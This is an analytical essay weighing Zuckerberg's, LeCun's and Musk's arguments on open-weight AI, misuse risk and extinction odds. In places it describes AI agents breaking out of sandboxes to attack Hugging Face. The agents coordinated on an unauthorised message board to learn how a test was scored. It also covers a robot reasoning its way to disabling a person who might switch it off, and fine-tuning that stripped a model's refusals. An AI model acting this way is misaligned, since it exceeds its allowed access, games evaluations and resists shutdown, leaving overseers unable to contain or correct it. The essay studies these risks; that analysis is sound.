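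So a defender with the newest closed model has a stronger AI than an attacker with the best open one, and has about half a year to use that advantage in cybersecurity. But this supports Zuckerberg's argument only if closed models stay ahead, and he told Patel that the best protection was good open-source AI that becomes the standard and in many ways "the leader". If open models had led, attackers would have had the strongest model on the day it came out. He could reply that defenders would have had it that day too, and that they outnumber attackers. That would be enough only if defenders could find holes and install fixes faster than attackers could exploit them, and the evidence from Firefox and PHP is not very encouraging.

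### One actor far ahead

Zuckerberg seems to hold the argument about concentrated power most strongly. He told Patel that he lay awake worrying more about an untrustworthy actor, such as a hostile government or company, having a very strong AI system than about an AI system itself doing something bad. He reasoned that AI will matter so much for economic strength and security that anyone far ahead could do a lot of damage, and that good open models keep others from falling far behind. Patel found this plausible and said he would prefer this future if it worked.

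Publishing weights raises the minimum AI capability available to everyone without lowering the maximum. A government that keeps its best model secret can also download everyone else's published models, build on them, and run more copies than a university or start-up can. Open weights therefore fall short of stopping a hostile state, though they do protect people against a milder kind of concentration, in which a few companies decide who may use AI and for what.

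In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. He wrote that adversaries are good at espionage, that the weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are not set up to stop a determined thief. Closed models would therefore, he argued, leave only a handful of big companies and America's rivals with the best AI. This is a serious argument about states, but it does little to address the worry about terrorists and criminals. An intelligence service that stole the weights would have reasons to keep them to itself, while publication makes them available to people who could never have stolen them.

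### An American standard

Zuckerberg made the fifth argument in the 2025 interview, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong open models. Patel asked why it mattered whether developers built on American models. Zuckerberg answered that models carry values and ways of seeing the world. He said French people had told Meta that an early Llama sounded like an American who had learned French. Its French was fine, but its outlook seemed slightly American. He said that some Chinese models also had certain values built in, and that a light fine-tune would not remove them. His other worry, mentioned earlier, was about hidden vulnerabilities in code.

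Patel doubted that there would be a lasting standard. He said that a developer who has built a product around DeepSeek can switch it to Llama 4 without much trouble, and that Llama itself had changed its architecture between generations. Zuckerberg's reply about values didn't really address this. If switching is easy, an early lead in open models gives America little lasting influence, though it would still matter which model people were using at any given time.

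The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about outside scrutiny. If many independent researchers can be trusted to find the flaws in an open model, they should find the traps in a Chinese one, and it would hardly matter who made it. If they can't, opening Llama does less for safety than Zuckerberg claimed in the letter. A company in France or India might also wonder why it should trust an American model more than a Chinese one.

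Zuckerberg thought developers could distil another company's reasoning model quite safely, with the filtering and testing he described, if they kept to mathematics and code, where they can check the answers. He called ordinary language "quite fraught" because the model's values come along with it. He said Meta had researched this a lot but gave no figures. Code seems less safe than mathematics, because a test that confirms a program works will not necessarily detect a back door in it.

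The fifth argument is about whose open models people will use, on the assumption that they will use somebody's. It supports an American company publishing good weights when China is already doing so, but not the claim that the world is safer with open weights than without them.

### Bioweapons and knowledge left out of training

Most of Zuckerberg's reasoning comes from cybersecurity, and Patel asked whether everything works like that, or whether bioweapons might be different. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything did, and that it made sense for the people most worried about AI to focus on biology. He suggested that developers leave certain knowledge out of training. He also admitted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if there were no other AI to balance them and understand the threat, and he called this something "we need to watch out for".

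Biology might favour the attacker. A vaccine has to go through design, trials and manufacture, then be injected into people one at a time while the disease spreads by itself, whereas a software company can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day. A stronger AI on the defending side might speed up the design, but the later steps would still take time. Patel had suggested fast vaccine research as a possible defence, but Zuckerberg went back to the hacking example instead of taking it up.

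His suggestion about training data has turned out to be good, within limits. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one on all of the data. For others, they filtered the data first, either removing every document that mentioned two or more terms from a list linked to dangerous biology or using a second program to judge what those documents were about. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

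They then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, which doesn't let a model compare the possible answers. More importantly for open weights, the filtering remained effective through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless encyclopedia text was enough to undo one method, which scrambles a model's internal handling of dangerous topics, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

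The weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding the scrambling method helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the passages. They note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so this may not add much danger. I'd guess the added danger is greater with a stronger model, which could connect many passages and explain them to a beginner. The models in the study were small, and the researchers tested knowledge, not the sort of laboratory coaching that Patel described.

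Filtering only some of the hazardous material out of a model's training data may achieve little. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no substantial difference on biology tests. Filtering would probably help less against hacking, because finding security holes largely takes the skills of an ordinary programmer, which every company wants its models to have.

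### Marginal risk

In the letter, Zuckerberg proposed that judgments about intentional harm start with whether a model can help people do more damage than information they could quickly find through Google. This is a test of marginal risk, which is the harm to expect if the company publishes the model minus the harm to expect from existing tools if it doesn't. The idea is sound, but the answer depends on what the estimate of harm without the release includes.

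Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups want to attack people through their browsers during the patch gap, and that 20 of them have the experts to do it. A company plans to release a model that would raise the number to 300. If nothing similar is available, the release adds 280 capable groups. If another open model already lets 290 groups do it, the release adds only 10. In both cases, the model is equally dangerous and 300 groups end up able to attack.

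The comparison should include only tools that those groups can get. Mythos Preview existed in April 2026, but criminals couldn't use it, so its existence would have been a poor excuse for publishing an equally capable model that month. After GLM-5.3 came out, a company with a similar model could fairly have said that publishing it would add little.

OpenAI made the most careful attempt to measure this when it released gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model gives beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

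Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack by a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which almost eliminated refusals without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles. In 2024, Patel had hoped for this kind of test.

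On one of OpenAI's four internal tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It scored lower than o3 on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk and went ahead.

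The researchers had not given the other open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also admitted that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their finding about hacking was out of date 14 months later, when GLM-5.3 was building attacks on a real browser.

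Wallace and colleagues warn that companies should also look at absolute risk, because a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a dangerous amount. In the example above, ten releases that each add 28 groups take the total from 20 to 300, just as the single large release does. Each company can truthfully say that its model went only slightly beyond the previous one, even if the previous one was its own.

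This is a better defense for a company that follows others than for one that leads. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that Llama had been the only really innovative open model a year earlier. If so, Meta could not have pointed to other open models of the same quality in 2024, and had to rely on the claim that Llama 3 wasn't very dangerous. By autumn 2026, it could point to GLM-5.3.

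## LeCun's podcast dismissals of existential risk

Zuckerberg allowed that Meta might one day build a model too dangerous to publish, but LeCun, then his chief AI scientist, thought the fear of catastrophe rested on mistakes about what intelligence is. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He made his case at length in March 2024, on his third visit to Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said that "AI doomers" rely on a set of assumptions that are "mostly false" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

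### What language models lack

LeCun's dismissal of existential risk starts from his low opinion of language models. He said an intelligent system needs an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had none of these, or only in a very primitive form. If he was right, a bigger Llama would never become the superintelligence people feared, and publishing it would not carry that risk.

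LeCun supported this by comparing the amount of text used to train a large model with the amount of visual data a child receives. The training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 megabytes a second, the child's optic nerve has carried about a quadrillion bytes in that time, about 50 times as much data as the training text. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more than a byte of video. LeCun later agreed, but said that the redundancy in video makes it good to learn from, because these systems learn by predicting one part of their data from another.

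He also argued that a model's errors compound. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With one error per thousand tokens, about 37 percent of 1,000-token answers would be sound, but only about 1 in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The assumption fails whenever a model can detect a mistake and go back to fix it, as a programmer does when code crashes.

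LeCun also said that a model does the same amount of computing for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people think longer about harder problems. But a model can use more computing on a harder problem by writing more tokens, and AI companies soon trained models to work through a problem in text before answering. LeCun had expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, and had said that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. He has been wrong about the blueprint so far, because the models that now reason at length still produce one token after another.

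GLM-5.3 worked alone for hours to build its attacks on Firefox. It could hardly have done this if it were unable to plan, or if its errors had accumulated as LeCun's formula implies.

LeCun still says that current AI is limited, but he has narrowed that claim. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he told another host, Jacob Effron, after leaving Meta that language models were useful products but a dead end on the path to human-level AI, because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. As 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except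 in mathematics and software development.

That is a large exception, because a model that finds an unknown security flaw in a browser is not replaying anything, and software runs the banks and power stations that a misused or runaway AI could damage. But the evidence from software isn't relevant to LeCun's doubts about the physical world. In 2024 he pointed out that no AI could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can.

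### Whether intelligent machines would want power

LeCun told Fridman that people see smarter species dominating others in nature and wrongly expect AI to do the same to humans. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has made a similar argument, saying there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun disagreed, saying that AI systems won't be a species competing with people and that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired. He said that social animals such as humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have this desire, but that orangutans, which he called almost as smart as people, don't. *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) had argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

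The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that article in an online thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a small probability *p* that somebody will switch it off on the way, and that the robot can disable this person without penalty. It succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and with certainty if it disables them, so it disables them however small *p* is. The robot has no hatred and "no built-in survival instinct", in Russell's words as Parlons Futur reprints them. It protects itself because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that the same steps are useful for very different goals.

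Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun's answer to this kind of worry, which he gave Fridman again in 2024, is that designers will write safeguards into a machine's objective. In Russell's example, if the coffee is worth 1 and the robot loses *c* for disabling anyone, it leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*, the chance of being switched off. That penalty is enough here, but designers must also anticipate other ways the robot could avoid being switched off, such as lying to the person or locking the door. LeCun admitted that guardrails would be hard to design and would sometimes be wrong, but he expected people to correct them as they went.

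Shortly before that thread, in August 2019, LeCun had made a point close to Russell's on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He called HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an example of value misalignment, and said a machine with an objective and no constraints will do "stupid things" to achieve it. He said societies have the same problem with people and deal with it through laws. But he thought it was too early to ask how to design a machine's objective, because autonomous intelligent machines didn't exist.

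By July 2026 they did, at least in a form that could cause trouble. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

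LeCun had "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it because it helped with the task, as Russell's argument predicts and as LeCun had said about HAL. LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in, and nothing METR found suggests that the agents wanted to dominate anyone. Still, his 2019 reason for putting the question off no longer applies.

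### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines. A turbojet runs at very high temperatures for up to 20 hours at a time, and two of them can carry an airliner halfway around the world. He told Fridman that engineers made them that reliable through decades of refinement, without a general theory of turbojet safety or a separate safety group at General Electric. Improving a turbojet also makes it safer, and he thought the same would be true of AI.

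The comparison leaves out the regulators, who make manufacturers prove that an engine can survive a bird strike or a broken blade before it carries passengers. It also holds only if failures stay small enough to learn from. An engine that explodes on a test stand leaves wreckage to study, and it can't detect the test and change its behavior, as an AI system might. LeCun called it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone, but he didn't explain how engineers could be sure of surviving every early mistake. Russell objects more broadly that the standard way of building AI makes a machine good at reaching its objective, whether or not that objective is good for people. A more capable machine with the wrong objective is therefore more dangerous.

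No accident could refute the claim that "better AI is safer AI" if "better" already includes being safe. If it means more capable, the attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim, because by LeCun's own account OpenAI had built agents that were too capable for its sandboxes.

He has also changed what he says about controlling language models. In 2024 he agreed with critics that they "are not controllable". Developers can fine-tune a model on the 80 percent or so of questions that most people ask, he said, but the remaining questions are endless, and a string of random characters may be enough to get past the model's training. He favoured a different design, objective-driven AI, which would choose each answer by minimising a cost. That cost would include guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans unless doing so hurts other humans. In Seoul, however, he said developers can fine-tune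 language models not to give dangerous answers.

The two statements are compatible, because fine-tuning can make dangerous answers rare without ruling them out. But an attacker will look for the exceptions, and with open weights can train the refusals away. The guardrails LeCun proposed have a similar weakness. He told Fridman that they could go into open systems too, and would guarantee a minimum of safety. Anyone who has the whole system could still delete a guardrail from its objective, and he didn't say how to stop that.

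### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun told Fridman that if some AI goes rogue, it will be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". Fridman asked about a system persuasive enough to serve as a weapon. LeCun answered that a propaganda machine built for Vladimir Putin would have to talk to people's AI assistants first, and the assistants would discard its messages as a spam filter does. Fridman then brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun saw no parallel, saying that AI advances continuously and every breakthrough spreads. He said other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, within three months.

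Zuckerberg made much the same argument a month later, and both versions are weak wherever attacking is easier than defending. Open weights also create a problem for LeCun's spam filter, because if millions of people use an assistant built on a published model, a propagandist can download the model and privately test messages against it until one gets through. Spammers can't do this with a filter that only its maker can run.

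LeCun said a much bigger danger than everything else was that a few companies on the west coast of the United States would control what everyone reads, since people would soon do almost everything online through AI assistants. Zuckerberg worried about a hostile power with much stronger AI, whereas LeCun drew an analogy to the free press, which a democracy needs to be diverse. He described a project to teach Llama 2 all 22 of India's official languages, and another to give people in Senegal medical information in their own languages.

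This is his best argument for open weights, and it would still have force if catastrophe were possible. It doesn't show that catastrophe is the smaller danger, which would require estimating both. It also depends on companies such as Meta, since only a few, according to LeCun, could afford to train a base model properly. If they stop publishing, everyone else has to use their last release.

### Forecasts that events can test

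Several of LeCun's statements in March 2024 were specific enough to fail, or would be with a date attached.

| Forecast | What would refute it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" | Its arrival before March 2034 | Undecided |
| AI breakthroughs spread quickly | One developer staying far ahead for years | Holding up, since open models trail closed ones by months |
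| A chatbot gives a would-be bioweapon maker nothing beyond a search engine and a library | A laboratory trial in which people with a chatbot do much better | Written knowledge tests can't settle it, because LeCun said the laboratory work was the hard part |
| The vast majority of AI systems will run on open platforms | Nothing yet, because he gave no date | Undecided |

LeCun's claim that superintelligence is "not going to be an event" is harder to judge, because he didn't say how fast progress would have to be to count as an event. He expected systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot to come first, and people to improve the guardrails at each step. That approach works only if each step leaves enough time to improve them. When Fridman suggested that progress might be gradual but still rapid, LeCun replied with the example of Putin's propaganda machine, which isn't relevant to speed.

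### How far LeCun spoke for Meta

Fridman overstated LeCun's authority when he described him as "at the head of Meta AI". LeCun had given up day-to-day management of FAIR years earlier to become chief scientist. The biography in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) links his former title to FAIR. When Fridman asked about the future of Llama, LeCun said he hoped later versions would learn from video and be able to plan, but he couldn't say when that research would reach the product.

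LeCun was still a reliable source on Meta's commercial reasoning in 2024. He gave Fridman much the same economic case for open releases that Zuckerberg gave Patel a month later. He added that Meta could earn money from businesses, such as a pizza place that takes orders through WhatsApp, and could buy any outside application that its customers found useful.

The two men had also long agreed about catastrophic risk from AI. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes a dinner at which people from Facebook tried to talk Musk out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told the table, according to LeCun.

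But Zuckerberg reserved the option of keeping a model closed, which LeCun didn't think necessary. In the 2024 interview LeCun called the spread of open platforms the "inevitable direction of history" and gave no example of a model that Meta should keep closed. If LeCun is right that progress comes in small steps, no single release may ever look like the qualitative change in Zuckerberg's 2024 condition, and Meta could publish every one without meeting it. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 would have surprised anyone who took LeCun's views for Meta's policy.

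They differed most about the technology. Zuckerberg staked his superintelligence laboratory on the kind of model that LeCun considered a dead end.

### After Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he said at a July 2026 conference that he had left to build world models. These systems predict how the world will change, including as a result of their own actions. His stated reason was therefore research, not a quarrel over open weights. Meta moved to a closed model within months, but his departure probably didn't cause this, because Zuckerberg had already written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

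LeCun's opinions hardly changed when he left Meta, which suggests that he had not held them for the company's sake. While still at Meta, he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", The Decoder reported. In October 2026 he told Fortune that Amodei was "completely deluded". But LeCun still has a stake in the debate, because AMI Labs stands to gain if investors decide that language models have reached their limits.

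By 2026 he was also saying that the warnings themselves do harm. In May he called chief executives who predict mass job losses "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). He also said that such talk was making high school students depressed. In October he said the same of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, but their motives don't affect whether Russell's robot would disable the person in its way.

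LeCun said of the sandboxes that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher, one of the people he criticises, said the same that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons why AI may do "great harm to the world".

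## Musk's stated odds of catastrophe

LeCun thinks the danger of extinction is imaginary, but Musk takes it seriously. Since founding xAI in 2023, Musk has given odds of 10 percent, 20 percent or 10 to 20 percent, though he has been much less consistent about which outcome they refer to.

| Date | Venue | Musk's figure | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, a technology conference | About 10 or 20 percent | AI "will end humanity" | Not given |
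| October 2024 | Investment conference in Riyadh | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" | Not given |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Only a 20% chance" | "Annihilation" | Not given |
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | 20 percent, "maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | Let the interviewer's 10 to 20 percent stand | Killer robots destroy civilisation | Not given |
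| September 2026 | Interview on Chinese state television | 10 percent | People are "replaced" | Not given, though the question was about life in ten years |

### Where the figures come from

Musk gave his first figure at the Abundance Summit, where he said that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who he thought put the risk at about 10 or 20 percent. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* pointed out that he did not explain the method behind the estimate. In a post on X that month, quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk ve esperanza en superinteligencia* (2024), he wrote that outcomes ranged "from terrible to great" and that great was more likely.

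He repeated the range in Riyadh that October and called AI "a significant existential threat". xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*), so Musk was willing to talk about the risk while asking investors for money. Four months later, he told Rogan there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation", which made the top of the range sound like good news.

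Musk gave his most specific answer on Ted Cruz's podcast, and it also caused the most confusion. One of the hosts asked how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes Musk as answering "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years. The transcript published by The Singju Post (2025) has only "Likely, maybe 10%" and ten years. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him AI Has a 20% Chance of Killing Us All* gives the same odds as The Spectator, but it also credits Musk with preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones, a remark the transcript attributes to a host. When Cruz retold the story in September 2026, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) presented the 18-month-old figure as new.

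The July 2026 figure wasn't a new estimate either. The interviewer asked whether the risk was still 10 to 20 percent, and Musk did not deny it, according to DoNews' *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026). Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* seems to describe the same interview but reads as though Musk volunteered the number.

The newest figure comes from an interview with 央视财经 (2026), the business channel of China's state broadcaster. Musk gave a 90 percent chance of a prosperous future in which everyone has a robot companion, and a 10 percent risk of being "replaced". The channel published his answers in Chinese, so his English wording is uncertain. He more likely meant that humanity would be replaced than that people would lose their jobs, because robots do most of the work in his good scenario too. One translated remark, in an interview that was partly about Tesla's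 robots, is not enough to conclude that he has become more optimistic.

### What Musk told Fridman

None of the figures in the table comes from Lex Fridman's podcast, though people sometimes assume that Musk gave these odds there. Only two of Musk's five known appearances on the podcast, in November 2023 and August 2024, came after he founded xAI. He gave no percentage for an AI catastrophe in the 2023 conversation. The 10 to 20 percent figure can't have originated in the 2024 episode, because Musk had used it five months earlier.

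Musk did warn Fridman about AI in 2023. He called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and said he had long pushed for oversight. He wanted an independent referee to monitor the leading companies and raise concerns publicly, even if it had no enforcement power. He said Hinton had spoken out but had left Google, and asked who would voice the concerns now. When Fridman asked about the pros and cons of publishing models, Musk again gave no odds.

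He was more willing to estimate other dangers. He thought the current probability of nuclear war was "quite low", although such a war could end civilisation. He also said that "annihilation of all life on earth is a certainty", because the expanding Sun will eventually boil the oceans. He thought this could happen in as little as half a billion years, and that people should settle other planets while they can.

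In the first of the earlier episodes, in April 2019, Musk and Fridman talked mostly about Tesla's driver-assistance software. Fridman also asked what Musk would ask a machine with general intelligence, and Musk answered, "What's outside the simulation". That November he presented Neuralink as a way for people to join with AI, since they could not outthink it. In December 2021 he talked mainly about rockets, Mars and self-driving cars.

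### Why the figures are hard to compare

An AI that "goes bad" might kill everyone, help a dictator stay in power forever, or cause an accident that kills a million people. The chance of extinction should therefore be lower than the total chance of a bad outcome, yet Musk gives the same range for both. He describes good outcomes just as broadly. He told Cruz that the glass was "80 to 90% full" and that extreme prosperity for all was 80 percent likely. The 90 and 10 percent he gave on Chinese television add up to 100. Taken literally, these figures leave almost no chance of a future that is disappointing but not catastrophic.

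Musk's odds also leave out humanity permanently losing control of AI, which many people who worry about AI would call a catastrophe. Musk expects this to happen. In February 2026 he told Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume that people could control it. Patel suggested that this made him a doomer "in some sense", and Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic. He told The Economist that people would no longer be in charge within ten years and compared their position to that of chimpanzees, according to АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия, но люди станут как шимпанзе* (2026).

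So in most of the futures Musk counts as good, AI is in charge and happens to treat people well. For anyone who considers AI being in charge a disaster in itself, his odds imply a chance of disaster far higher than 20 percent.

The missing dates also matter, because the yearly risk depends on the period. If a catastrophe has the same chance *h* each year and a total chance *p* within *n* years, then (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*. Musk's answer to Cruz covers both a 20 percent chance in five years, or about 4.4 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance in ten years, or about 1 percent a year. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity and we should stop developing it now* gives Hinton's estimate as 10 percent within 20 years, or about half a percent a year. Musk may therefore have agreed with Hinton in 2024 and a year later given a yearly risk up to eight times as high, without changing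 his stated percentage.

Musk's predicted dates are unreliable. He admitted to Fridman that he was "pathologically optimistic on schedule". In Riyadh he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person can within a year or two, and anything all people combined can do about three years after that, which put the second milestone at 2028 or 2029. By July 2026 he was saying that AI might surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, so possibly as late as 2031, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

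Musk's odds have hardly changed in the meantime, though a careful estimate would normally change as models became more capable and researchers learned more about how they behave. Good and bad news might have cancelled out, but Musk has never shown how he gets his number, so it probably means little more than "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

### Reconciled to the risk

In July 2025, when xAI launched its model Grok 4, Musk called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying". He asked whether superior machine intelligence would be bad or good for humanity, and thought it would most likely be good. If it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That wish is compatible with any estimate of the odds.

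He seemed to go further with Patel, who asked why an AI that had turned on people wouldn't follow them to Mars. "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about," Musk said. He said that consciousness was the important thing and that most future intelligence would be artificial. He added that it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, ideally including human intelligence. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AI to carry on even if something happened to humans, Musk said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

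This is consistent with Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, since a person can think AI quite likely to kill everyone and still worry more about something else. But it affects how bad Musk thinks that outcome would be. Someone who cares about intelligence of any kind loses less if AI replaces people than someone who cares only about people, and so will accept a higher risk to people for the same gain.

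Musk stated his attitude most clearly in the Economist interview. He had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, but he now said he saw no way to stop the progress and had decided to look on the bright side. Even if a stop button existed, he said, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely outcome was amazing abundance. His advice was to "enjoy the ride". When the interviewer expressed shock at the odds, he answered that the universe would end someday anyway. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) reported that he gave a similar answer that September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, joking that everyone was going to die anyway.

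The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) noted that Musk recorded the Economist interview the day before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so he wasn't dismissing that incident. But his answer about the end of the universe is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman in 2023, when he treated the death of all life in half a billion years as a reason to hurry to other planets. In 2026 he treated an even more distant end as a reason to relax about a danger he had placed within ten years. The best defence is that he thinks he can do something about Mars but can't stop AI. That would explain why he has stopped trying to halt AI, though it wouldn't reduce the danger.

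### What a 20 percent chance implies

Musk justifies leaving the stop button alone only by which outcome is most likely, but the decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. A player of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will also most likely survive, and the chance of dying, about 17 percent, falls inside Musk's range. Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *G* how much better abundance would be than the present, and *L* how much worse extinction would be. If the button stopped AI for good, pressing it would be right when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. At 20 percent, extinction would have to be more than four times as bad as abundance is good, and at 10 percent, more than nine times.

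Many people would say that extinction easily passes either test, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Others give less weight to people who don't yet exist, or more to the billions alive now who could escape poverty and disease. Both groups can accept Musk's 20 percent and still disagree with each other about the button. The case for a temporary pause depends instead on whether the extra time would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay.

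Musk's actual choice, however, was whether to start one more AI company, so what matters is how much that company changes the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 20 percent without xAI. If xAI lowered it to 19 percent, founding the company would save about 80 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. If xAI instead pushed its competitors to hurry and raised the risk to 21 percent, about 80 million more people would die in expectation. Musk could hold the 20 percent estimate in either case, so he needs a separate argument that xAI lowers the risk.

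People who hold similar odds behave differently. In September 2026 a top Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A danger that large may lead one person to stay and work on safety and another to leave.

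Musk's own suggestions have been modest. He told The Economist that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and that the government should step in only if a company wasn't addressing a problem others had flagged (Fortune, *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models before release*). In the Chinese interview he proposed a working group to study AI safety regulation, with China and the United States as its most important members. These steps are small enough to make sense even to someone who puts the risk at a tenth of Musk's figure.

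Musk's estimate does make it hard to excuse skipping cheap precautions. A $10 million testing programme that removed one part in 20,000 of a 20 percent risk of extinction would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each. That would be a bargain whether or not Musk was right to start xAI. If xAI neglected such tests, that would be much harder to reconcile with his estimate than his decision to start the company.

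## Musk's case for building xAI and for delayed open release

Musk argues that xAI makes a catastrophe less likely. He distrusts the companies that were already building AI, and he thinks xAI can give its AI a goal that would lead it to keep people around.

### From OpenAI to xAI

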